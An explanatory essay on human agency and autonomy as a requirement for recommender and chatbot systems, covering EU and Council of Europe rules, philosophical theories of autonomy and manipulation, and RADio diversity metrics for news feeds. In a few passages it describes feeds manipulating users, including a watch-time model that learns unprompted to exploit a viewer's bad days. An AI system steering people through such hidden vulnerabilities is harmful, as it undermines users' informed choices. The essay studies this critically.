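# Human agency and autonomy as a requirement for recommender and content systems in democracies

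## The requirement and where it comes from

Human agency and autonomy is a standard requirement in European and international principles for artificial intelligence. It holds that an AI system should leave its users able to make their own informed choices, and that people should remain able to supervise, correct and stop the system. The requirement was written for all kinds of AI, from medical software to credit scoring. It matters particularly for software that decides what citizens read and watch, because that material partly shapes the political opinions they vote on.

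A recommender system selects and orders items for each user. Examples include TikTok's For You feed, YouTube's list of suggested videos and the personalised front page of a news app. In a typical design, the system gathers a pool of candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to click on, like, reply to or keep watching each one, combines these predictions into a score, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Engineers call the quantity the system maximises its ranking objective. The measurable behaviour it predicts is called engagement. A content system produces the text itself, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about a party's tax plans or the AI summary that now appears above many search results.

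Official texts often use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, but a person can have one without the other. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form aims they would endorse on reflection and to act on them, though philosophers dispute what that requires. Agency is the practical ability to make choices and have them take effect, such as by telling a feed to show less celebrity gossip and then seeing less of it. A user may have many feed settings without ever having considered what they want from the feed, or may know what they want but find no setting for it. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system, whether or not they use it themselves.

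### The 2019 guidelines

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent advisory body, in June 2018. That December, its 52 members published the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which listed ten requirements in alphabetical order. One was "Respect for Human Autonomy", and another was "Governance of AI Autonomy", by which the group meant human oversight. The draft received more than 500 comments. The final version of 8 April 2019 has seven requirements, and the first is "human agency and oversight", according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

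The merger put agency and oversight under one heading, though they do not always go together. If a platform's engineers have complete control over a feed and its users have none, the feed does well on oversight but badly on agency. The shared heading makes this difference easy to miss.

PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, a guidance page from a research project on the ethics and law of information technology, reproduces the final wording, under which AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making. They should do this by strengthening the user's agency, and so serve as "enablers to a democratic, flourishing and equitable society". They should also foster fundamental rights and leave room for human oversight.

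Fundamental rights are those in the EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. They include privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and freedom of information. The group wants developers to assess a system's effect on these rights before anything else.

On human agency, the group wants users to have the knowledge and tools to understand a system and, where possible, challenge it. It also warns against influence that people find hard to detect, such as manipulation, deception and conditioning.

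Human oversight comes in three forms. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and then monitor the running system. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. A feed makes a new ranking each time somebody opens an app, so it is hard to picture a person being able to intervene in every one.

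In the sentence about democracy, AI is meant to serve a democratic society by supporting the individual user's agency. This rests on the substantial assumption that good conditions for each citizen add up to good conditions for all of them. Even if every user got exactly the feed they would choose, the public might still have few facts in common. The group seems to have seen this gap, since it placed separate questions about "society at large or democracy" under its sixth requirement, on societal and environmental well-being.

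### How this differs from preventing harm

The seven requirements are based on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The agency requirement comes from the principle of autonomy. A system can satisfy the principle of harm prevention without meeting the agency requirement.

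A recommender can deny a user any say over what she sees without injuring her by any ordinary measure. Suppose a woman reads the news in an app that ranks stories by predicted clicks. She would like to follow her town council, but the app shows her football because she clicked on it twice last month. She cannot find out why, and no setting changes it. Nothing she sees is false or illegal, and none of it distresses her. People can also come to harm while exercising their agency, as when a man deliberately sets his feed to show unfiltered war footage and sleeps badly as a result.

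Human agency and harm prevention remain separate principles in practice, even if harm is defined broadly enough to include having no say, because they require different evidence. A company that wants to show its feed is harmless will look at users' mental health, their exposure to illegal content, and perhaps their political hostility. None of those figures would show whether users can steer the feed. The remedies also differ and sometimes conflict, since a platform can reduce harm by removing or demoting material that some users want to see.

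A better objection is that the stakes are often low. The expert group conceded in its 2018 draft that a system recommending songs does not raise the same sensitivities as one recommending critical medical treatment, and a person with no say over a playlist loses very little. Political news has higher stakes. A single story matters about as little as a single song, but over months the selection of stories shapes what a voter thinks the issues are.

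The group turned its requirements into a questionnaire for companies. A pilot ran from June to December 2019 and included fifty in-depth interviews, and the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), came out in July 2020. Its section on "human agency and autonomy" explicitly lists recommender systems, along with predictive policing and financial risk analysis. The questions cover whether users know that content or advice comes from an algorithm, whether they might rely on the system too much, and whether it might unintentionally interfere with their decisions. Others cover attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation, and what the company has done about each.

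These are good questions for a feed, but almost all of them concern risks, and none in that subsection is about whether users can change what the system does for them. The guidelines call for systems that support agency, but the checklist mostly tests whether a system undermines it. The woman with the football stories could be using an app whose makers had answered every question honestly and well.

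ALTAI is also voluntary, and companies fill it in themselves. No regulator collects the answers, and a bad answer carries no penalty. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud's *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* describes a trial in which three researchers and the company involved each independently assessed an off-the-shelf product recommender.

### The Council of Europe's convention

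Binding rules came by two routes, one of them through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights. In May 2019, a few weeks after the guidelines appeared, its members' foreign ministers agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. This led to a framework convention on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In its comments on the draft, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly said that protecting democratic processes as well as human rights would be a significant added value of the convention, and it named manipulation of public opinion among the dangers.

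The European Commission reprinted the full text in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Article 2 defines AI systems as machines that generate "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", which includes both recommender and content systems. Article 5 requires states to have measures that seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and "their ability to freely form opinions". Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and Article 8 requires states to ensure adequate transparency and oversight.

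According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), democracy rests on the assumptions that individuals have agency, the "capacity to form an opinion and act on it", and influence, the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf". This definition of agency includes some of what philosophers would call autonomy. AI can strengthen or undermine both capacities. On Article 7, the report goes further than the expert group's checklist, stating that individual autonomy requires people to have control over the use and impact of AI technologies in their lives. A feed that users cannot control does not meet that requirement, even if it harms no one.

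It is less clear how much a state must do about such a feed. The drafters count "algorithmic content selection" among the uses of AI that can damage rights and democratic processes, and they mention manipulative content curation. But their examples of measures to protect free opinion are defences against foreign election interference and disinformation, threats from hostile outsiders that have little to do with how a ranking ordinarily works. They add that Article 5 does not alter existing standards on freedom of expression. A state may also "adopt or maintain" measures, so it can comply by pointing to laws it already has.

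The convention is least strict about private companies, which run nearly all the large feeds. States must apply it in full to public authorities and to anyone acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the explanatory report. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists declarations from three parties under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the principles by implementing its own AI Act, noting that other EU laws may contribute.

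The convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Treaty Database showed no other ratification as of late October. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the signatories are member states and could supply those three. For now, Articles 5 and 7 state what governments have agreed to aim at, and citizens cannot enforce them against platforms.

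### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The other route was EU legislation. The European Commission says the expert group's work largely inspired the February 2020 white paper on its approach to AI. Recital 27 of the 2024 AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven headings. It explains human agency and oversight as developing and using AI as a tool that serves people, respects personal autonomy and remains under appropriate human control. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties themselves, so the requirement binds companies only where an article of the Act gives it effect.

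The AI Act is a general law on AI that sorts systems and uses into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The next level covers high-risk uses such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring, and carries the Act's main human-oversight duties. The Act bans manipulation by feeds only when it is harmful, whereas the guidelines treat autonomy and harm as separate concerns.

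The Digital Services Act, or DSA, updates the EU's older rules on the liability of online services, and it regulates platforms whether or not their software is called AI. The EU adopted it in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Online platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. And they must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are society-wide risks arising from their service, such as risks to elections, civic discourse or fundamental rights.

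Of these laws, the DSA regulates feeds most directly and draws least on the 2019 guidelines. It gives users of the largest platforms a choice about profiling, but even a feed without profiling can be one they do not understand and would not have picked.

Anyone who wants to apply the requirement to a feed or a chatbot must therefore answer three questions. What does it mean for such a system to support people's autonomy, beyond not harming them? How can ranking erode that autonomy, and how much erosion do researchers find when they measure it? And who, if anyone, can in practice oversee a system that makes choices faster than people can read them: its users, the company's staff or a regulator?

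## What it takes for a user to be autonomous

An autonomous person's motives must be her own, not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces (*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). Philosophers disagree mainly about what makes a motive a person's own.

Accounts of autonomy disagree even about ordinary behaviour. Suppose Marta opens a video app at ten in the evening, meaning to spend ten minutes on news about a coming election. Each clip starts as the last one ends, in an order that maximises predicted watch time, and she puts the phone down at midnight. She could have closed the app at any moment, but she did not do what she set out to do. Whether that makes her less than fully autonomous depends on which account one accepts.

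### Endorsing one's own desires

The most influential account of autonomy began with Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982), which later authors developed into a theory of autonomy. Frankfurt called a desire to do something, such as watch another clip, a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. If a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. Her will is free if she can make that desire the one that does move her.

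Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates it, fights it and always loses. Another, whom he called a wanton, takes the drug without considering whether he wants that desire to determine what he does. A third is delighted to be an addict, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Marta might resemble any of these men, and the app would record the same two hours in each case. If she wants to stop at eleven, wants that wish to determine what she does, and goes on watching anyway, she lacks the will she wants. If she never considers the matter, she has no volition for the app to frustrate, though Frankfurt would not call her will free either. If she loves losing an evening this way, she watches of her own free will, even if she could not have stopped.

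Few viewers are as helpless as Frankfurt's addicts, and Marta may be weak-willed rather than compelled. Watson admitted that his theory, set out in "Free Agency" (1975), does not distinguish weakness of will from compulsion.

Watson's main objection was that Frankfurt had not justified the authority he gave to second-order desires. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so adding one to Marta's conflict does not settle which desire she should act on. She might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his craving. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of higher and higher desires by committing herself decisively, after which she has no further question to ask. Watson started instead from values, which he took to be the aims and principles that a person would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good life. A person can want something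 without valuing it, as when a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet but sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person acts unfreely when her own desires keep her from acting on her values.

This fits Marta better, though it makes her values harder to identify. The guilt she feels at midnight might come from parents who thought all television a waste of time, and Watson did not count inherited attitudes as values unless the person still stands by them. He also noticed that a strong desire can influence someone's judgement while it lasts. At eleven Marta might sincerely think the next clip is worth her time, but disagree at breakfast. A company that asks users what they value could therefore get different answers during a session and the next day.

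Neither theory deals well with people whose values someone else has engineered. Watson conceded that the citizens of *Brave New World*, conditioned by their rulers from birth to love their place in society, could pass Frankfurt's test, and that his own account has the same problem. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) required people not only to identify with what motivates them but also to have come to do so in a way that meets certain procedural standards, a condition he called procedural independence. No influence may make that process "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning among such influences.

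Suppose Marta found shouting matches between politicians tiresome two years ago, but came to enjoy them as the app showed her more, and is now a contented viewer. On Frankfurt's account, her contentment settles whether she is autonomous, but on Dworkin's it also matters how the app changed her taste. Friends and newspapers change people's tastes too, so a theory like Dworkin's has to specify which influences are acceptable, and philosophers have not agreed on a list. Vice argues that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

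Dworkin later dropped the demand for identification. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them. By that standard, one lost evening proves little about Marta's autonomy, but a month of trying and failing to break the habit would matter more.

### Options and other people

Joseph Raz paid more attention to a person's circumstances. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he gave three conditions for an autonomous life: the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. His example of inadequate options was a man stuck in a pit with enough food. The man can decide only things like whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, and more choices of that kind would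 not help him.

A feed can offer Marta a million clips and still leave her with one decision, whether to watch or swipe. Unlike someone trapped in a pit, she can open a newspaper or go to bed. The comparison to the pit does fit a person whose town has lost its newspaper and who gets all her local politics from one app.

Independence is the harder condition in Marta's case. Raz thought that manipulation corrupts how people choose among their options without changing the options themselves, so his verdict would depend on whether the app's designers manipulated her to keep her using it. If they didn't, she can be annoyed with herself and still autonomous, but if they did, she was not fully autonomous, even if she enjoyed the time and would gladly do it again. Frankfurt's account gives the opposite result in both cases.

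On relational accounts of autonomy, people acquire and use the capacity for self-rule in their relationships with others, which may strengthen or stunt it. Feminist philosophers proposed these accounts as alternatives to the picture of an autonomous person as someone who works out her aims alone, and Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of them in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) defends one of the more demanding versions, in which self-respect and respect from others are part of autonomy itself. A person may come to believe that she is incapable of judging for herself if others treat her that way.

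Suppose Marta's family taught her that politics was for men. She swipes past the election clips, the app shows her fewer of them, and by polling day she sees none. She is content with this and would defend it after calm reflection. Frankfurt would consider her preference autonomous, while Dworkin's judgment would depend on her upbringing. Stoljar has argued that a preference is not autonomous if it rests on an oppressive norm, even when the person has reflected on it and endorses it. Philosophers call this a substantive account because it judges the content of people's preferences, whereas Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts are procedural.

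Stoljar's approach has merit here, but it would be a poor basis for regulating political content. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that substantive accounts can imply that oppressed people are less responsible for their choices, and less eligible to take part in democratic deliberation, than their oppressors. Basing regulation on such accounts would also let a company or a ministry decide which political tastes are authentic. It seems safer to share relational theories' concern with people's circumstances, including whether an app treats a few skipped election clips as a settled lack of interest, without judging the content of people's preferences.

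### Competence and authenticity

Most of these theories require both competence, which covers abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity, which concerns whether the desires a person acts on are her own. *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy* (del Valle and Lara, 2023) applies this division to recommenders. It uses Value Sensitive Design, a method for taking human values into account during the design of a technology, to build a value hierarchy. This is a chart that leads from a general value down to specific design requirements, and the paper tries it out on an imaginary recommender.

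The division is useful because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If Marta lost track of time because the app covers the phone's clock, the app impaired her competence, and a visible clock would help. If she knew how late it was but kept watching things she does not care about, a clock would not help, and she would need a feed that took account of what she does care about.

Neither requirement should be set too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that very few people, if any, attain. Marta has basic autonomy throughout her evening, and designers should respect her as someone who can run her own life. The ideal is still useful for comparing designs, since one app may bring people closer to it than another.

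### What behaviour leaves out

Recommenders have particular trouble with authenticity because they infer what users want from behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Étienne Brown, 2026) starts from Frankfurt's idea that people are true to themselves, in one sense, when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Social media recommenders rely mainly on engagement, but people who behave the same way can have very different second-order desires, meaning desires about what to want. A system that relies on engagement therefore cannot track those desires, and will often show people things they would rather not want.

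Brown imagines a viewer who skips one video and stops for twelve seconds on the next. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or think them a waste of time even though this one caught his eye. He may have hated it, or not been watching at all because his spouse started talking to him. The recommender records the same twelve seconds in each case and is likely to respond with more such videos. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s about inferring preferences from choices. An observer who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether she is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

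Brown's conclusion that behaviour cannot reveal second-order desires is a little too strong. A company can learn almost nothing from one pause, but a user who deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Wednesday has given some evidence of misgivings about using it. Brown also acknowledges that platforms combine engagement with other estimates, such as whether an item is clickbait. Brown does show that a company cannot assume watch time measures what people endorse, and that how far the two diverge has to be measured.

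Brown also argues that recommenders can help users know themselves, which authenticity requires. Critics tend to overlook this benefit. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people who defer to an algorithm about their own minds give up the task of making up their minds. Brown replies that the suggestions raised a question that House answered herself, so she did not defer to an algorithm.

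People can misread what they see in their feeds. In an example Brown invented, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, notices a lot of conservative religious content in her feed. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the app was responding mainly to the London neighbourhood she lives in. A voter whose feed fills up with one party's videos could similarly misjudge her own politics. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities between users they rely on. Giving users more control also has a drawback. If House had specified everything she wanted to hear, she might never have come across the playlists that made her think.

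### Manipulation and where the law draws the line

Both Dworkin and Raz rule out manipulation, so their accounts need a definition of it. An influential definition, from *Online Manipulation* (2019) by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities to steer her behaviour. Brown recounts one of their examples, a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "overwhelmed". When the story broke in 2017, Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by emotional state. If a company did so, a teenager who saw a diet advertisement at her lowest moment would not know why it had appeared then, and could not take the timing into account when deciding what to do.

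By this definition Marta's evening is a mixed case. She knows that the next clip starts by itself, so autoplay is not hidden. But suppose she watches longest after a bad day at work, and the system shows her different clips on those days. She is unlikely to know that, and the company's engineers may not know it either, because a model trained to maximise watch time can learn to exploit such a pattern without anyone looking for it.

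Michael Klenk, among others, argues that manipulation can be open. A mother who tells her adult son that his moving abroad will kill her is openly manipulating him. Much hidden influence is also innocent, such as a newspaper typeface that helps readers through a long article without most of them noticing. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Klenk proposes that manipulators are all careless in the same way. They want to influence someone but do not care whether their method shows that person any reason to think, feel or act as they wish.

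If manipulation must be hidden, a company can avoid the charge by posting a notice that it orders clips to keep people watching, even though Marta will stay up just as late. Klenk's definition rules this out, but it is very broad. A feed ranked purely by watch time doesn't take account of viewers' reasons, but neither do most catchy headlines and advertising jingles, which few people would class with emotional blackmail. Only people can be careless, so applying the definition to a feed also means looking for carelessness in those who chose the ranking objective and kept it after they saw the results. Even so, Klenk's definition seems the better guide to feeds, because many of their techniques work even though they are common knowledge.

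Some influence is unavoidable, since every app has to put something first. *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, by Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, describes a range from small nudges, which use people's habits and biases to steer them while leaving every option open, to manipulation that is deliberate and targeted.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some practices at the far end of this range. As Djeffal and colleagues recount, the 2021 draft covered "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The final text adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Using such a technique is banned only if it has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be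 reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The legislators' position on hiddenness is closer to Klenk's. Recital 29 also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, and it does not require that anyone intended the harm. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion. One example they give of persuasion is a system that makes personalised recommendations using transparent algorithms and user controls. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration, reversibility and accumulation, and on how vulnerable the victims are.

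Marta would have no case, because losing sleep for one night is not significant harm. A 14-year-old who lost sleep for a year would have a stronger case, though a regulator would still have to prove that the feed used a prohibited technique and that the technique had this effect. A feed could manipulate millions of adults slightly every day without breaching Article 5(1)(a), so compliance is weak evidence that a feed supports its users' autonomy.

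### Who speaks for the user

Marta could fairly object if a philosopher or a company decided that she is her real self at breakfast but not when she is watching at eleven. Frankfurt allowed that second-order volitions can be capricious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that people's reflective judgements are often rationalisations. It also reports Sarah Buss's argument that acting on a whim can express what someone cares about better than acting on a considered judgement. Lecture notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College invite students to think of someone who would be freer if he acted on a desire he wishes he did not have. A good example would be a loyal party member who is ashamed of wanting to hear the other side's speeches.

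Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that the idea of a "real" self can let rulers claim to know what people would want if they were wiser, ignore what they do want, and call the result freedom.

But a company can give weight to Marta's reflection without deciding which of her wishes reflects her real self. It has to rank clips by something, and ranking by watch time already favours her wish to keep watching at eleven over her plan to watch for ten minutes. She has given evidence of both wishes. Her stated aims deserve some weight because they are hers too, and because they contain information that her viewing does not.

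Whether a platform may act on those aims depends on how it learned of them. Paternalism means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. If Marta sets a ten-minute limit and the app enforces it, the company is carrying out her instruction. She may resent the limit when it takes effect, but if she can lift it after a short delay, the company doesn't have to judge which of her wishes is wiser. If the company instead infers from her habits that she would rather be asleep and cuts her off without being asked, it is acting paternalistically, even if its guess is good.

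Guesses of this kind are worse when they concern politics. A company might decide that Marta would, on reflection, prefer calmer political coverage, and demote her candidate's angrier speeches. It would be imposing its own idea of a good citizen and attributing it to her. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, discusses the demotion of fake news under the heading of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's access to information in order to improve their understanding. A company may have good reasons to demote a false story, such as the damage it does to other people, but it should give those reasons openly and not claim to be carrying out its users' deeper wishes.

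Users also need some way to contest claims that they are not autonomous. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) argues that theories like Frankfurt's and Dworkin's do not easily explain how people dispute whether somebody is autonomous. A platform that overrode its users because it judged them not to be autonomous would have a commercial interest in that judgment.

None of this protects manipulative design. If a regulator makes a company remove a trick that keeps Marta watching, the regulator is interfering with the company, but Marta can still watch as long as she likes.

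### Tests for a feed

Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish a thin respect for autonomy, which means not obstructing people, from a thicker kind, which means helping them become self-governing. A check for harm can miss failures of either kind. The accounts above suggest five tests that would catch more of these failures.

1. When users think about it away from the feed, do they approve of what it shows them and of the time they spend on it? This is Frankfurt's and Watson's concern. After the paternalism objection, the evidence should come mainly from what users say, and the company should not fill gaps with theories about their better selves.
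2. Would they still approve if they knew how the system had influenced their tastes? Dworkin's condition of procedural independence requires this.
3. Did the people who built the feed care whether it gives users good reasons to watch, read or believe something, or only whether it works? Klenk's definition of manipulation turns on this, and internal documents about the choice of ranking objective would be useful evidence.
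4. Can users get something that differs in ways they care about, and does the feed stay changed when they ask for it? Raz's condition of adequate options leads here, as does the ordinary idea of agency.
5. Do the answers hold for users with little time, confidence or technical skill? Relational accounts draw attention to these people, whom an average can easily conceal.

The news app that kept showing football to a woman who wanted to follow her town council fails the fourth test outright. The man who deliberately fills his feed with war footage and sleeps badly may have a feed that passes all five. The second test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what Marta would enjoy now if she had used a different feed for the past two years.

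## What democratic deliberation asks of a ranking

Each of these five tests concerns one user at a time, so a feed could pass them all for everyone in a town and still serve the town's politics badly.

Suppose a local council plans to close one of its two secondary schools. Parents at that school follow the story closely, so their feeds show them more of it. Everyone else's feed is full of football, gardening or national politics. They would approve of their feeds on reflection, but most of them vote in the next council election without knowing about the closure. Each person's feed suits them individually, yet the parents cannot put their case to the people whose votes they need.

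A citizen's autonomy is partly collective. Marta lives under rules that other people's votes help to make, so her control over her own life depends on what those people know. She also forms her opinions partly by hearing what others say against them. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) gives the media two jobs, to inform each citizen and to maintain a public forum where opposing ideas meet. Personalisation can help inform each citizen while damaging the forum. A printed front page did some of both jobs, because everyone who bought the paper saw the same one. *Designing What's News*, an ethnography of a large regional news organisation in Denmark, describes how a personalisation algorithm broke up that shared selection and how editors came to see their democratic mission as at stake.

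### Four front pages

How much a shared selection matters depends on what citizens must do in a democracy. Helberger described three kinds of news recommender, drawn from liberal, participatory and deliberative theories of democracy. She also sketched a critical kind, which *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) developed further. The four kinds can be compared by the front page each would give Tom, who reads about football and occasionally house prices, if the school story broke on an ordinary weekday.

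On the liberal model, a citizen's main political task is to vote, and he can otherwise spend his attention as he likes. Tom gets football and house prices. He might see the closure if it were serious enough to count as an alarm, or if he had shown an interest in schools, and he would see more local politics in the weeks before an election. He could change the settings, choose a different ranking method or read without being profiled, but nobody would nudge him towards politics.

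The participatory model expects citizens to take part in governing, so everyone's page includes coverage of the closure. The articles can differ by reader. Tom might get a short explainer, and an accountant a long piece on the school budget. Across the coverage, opinions appear roughly in proportion to their support in society. The tone can be rousing, since the aim is to get people to the council meeting.

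Deliberative theorists think people form and revise their preferences by weighing arguments. A front page based on this view would also carry the closure, but it would give each side equal space, regardless of its popularity, and use calm language. Personalisation still has a use. If Tom had read only the council's case, the system could look for a good argument against it.

Critical theorists object that calm, balanced debate favours people who are already confident and well connected. A page ranked by their standard might open with the angry words of a mother who has no car and would have to get two children across town every morning.

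These pages conflict, and no ranking can remove the conflict. If 80% of residents support the closure, their view gets about 80% of the space on the participatory page, half on the deliberative page and much less on the critical one. Pushing Tom towards the story counts as interference under the liberal model, but leaving him to his football counts as neglect under the participatory one. The models also have different implications for filter bubbles, the closed circles of agreeable material that critics of personalisation fear. Deliberative theorists have most reason to worry about them. But as Helberger points out, a liberal could welcome a bubble that deepens an expert's knowledge, and a marginalised group might find the courage to speak out inside one.

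One practical compromise is to divide the page. Helberger suggests a site could put what everyone should know in a common section and offer personal recommendations as an extra. Tom would still get his football stories, and he would also see that a school was closing.

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) describes most current recommenders as inadvertently following the liberal model, which seems generous to feeds ranked by engagement. Helberger's liberal recommender has to carry out its users' own choices, and she warns that systems can ignore or misread what users want. A feed that treats every pause as a request for more of the same does not clearly meet her condition, and it could fail on all four models.

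### Turning a model into a measurement

Computer scientists usually measure the diversity of a list by the average difference between its items, for instance in vocabulary. By that measure, a front page with a recipe, a match report and a story about a celebrity wedding is diverse, even though it contains no political news. The measure also barely distinguishes between systems. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested four recommenders on data from Microsoft News, all of them scored between 0.98 and 0.99.

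Their own metrics, called RADio, instead compare two distributions. One describes the feed, for example the share of its items that express each viewpoint. The other describes whatever the feed should be compared with. There are five metrics:

- Calibration compares the topics in a user's recommendations, or how hard the articles are to read, with those in the user's reading history.
- Fragmentation compares the news stories recommended to one user with those recommended to another, averaged over many pairs of users.
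- Activation compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all the available articles.
- Representation compares the viewpoints in the recommendations with those in the available articles.
- Alternative voices compares how often people from minority and majority groups appear in the recommendations with how often they appear in the available articles.

Each score is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the available articles about the school divide evenly for and against closure, while Tom's feed has nine articles for it and one against. The pool's distribution P is (0.5, 0.5), and the feed's distribution Q is (0.9, 0.1). Their average, M, is (0.7, 0.3). The divergence is then

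JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The sum for the pool is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126. The sum for the feed is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3), or about 0.168. The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.147 bits. Even a feed with ten articles in favour and none against would score only 0.311, because it would still share one viewpoint with the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the square root of the divergence, which has the mathematical properties of a distance. On that scale, Tom's feed would score 0.383.

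So far the one dissenting article counts the same wherever it appears, although Tom is much more likely to read the top item than the tenth. RADio corrects for this with rank weighting, which gives the top item a weight of 1, the next a weight of 1/2, and so on down to 1/10, then divides each weight by the total. Putting the dissenting article first gives it about 34% of the weight and lowers the divergence to 0.019 bits. Putting it last gives it about 3% and raises the divergence to 0.230 bits, so reordering the same ten articles can make the score twelve times as high. These weights assume that attention drops steeply down the page, which may be wrong for some designs. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) switched rank weighting off to study diversity regardless of position.

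Whether a divergence is good or bad depends on which model of democracy one chooses. The table gives the targets that Vrijenhoek and colleagues set in 2024, with a dash where a model has no target.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (reading difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
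| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Proportional | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

To measure representation, the models need different comparison distributions. Suppose 80% of the available articles support the closure, and so do 80% of those in Tom's feed. The feed's divergence is 0 from the participatory model's proportional target, which is a perfect score, 0.073 bits from an equal target of 50/50, and 0.278 bits from the critical model's inverse target of 20/80, which is a poor score.

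On the Microsoft News data, the four recommenders scored around 0.9 for fragmentation, so two readers rarely got the same stories. This is acceptable under the liberal model of democracy but a failure under the deliberative one. Personalisation was not clearly the cause, since a random selection scored higher, at 0.94.

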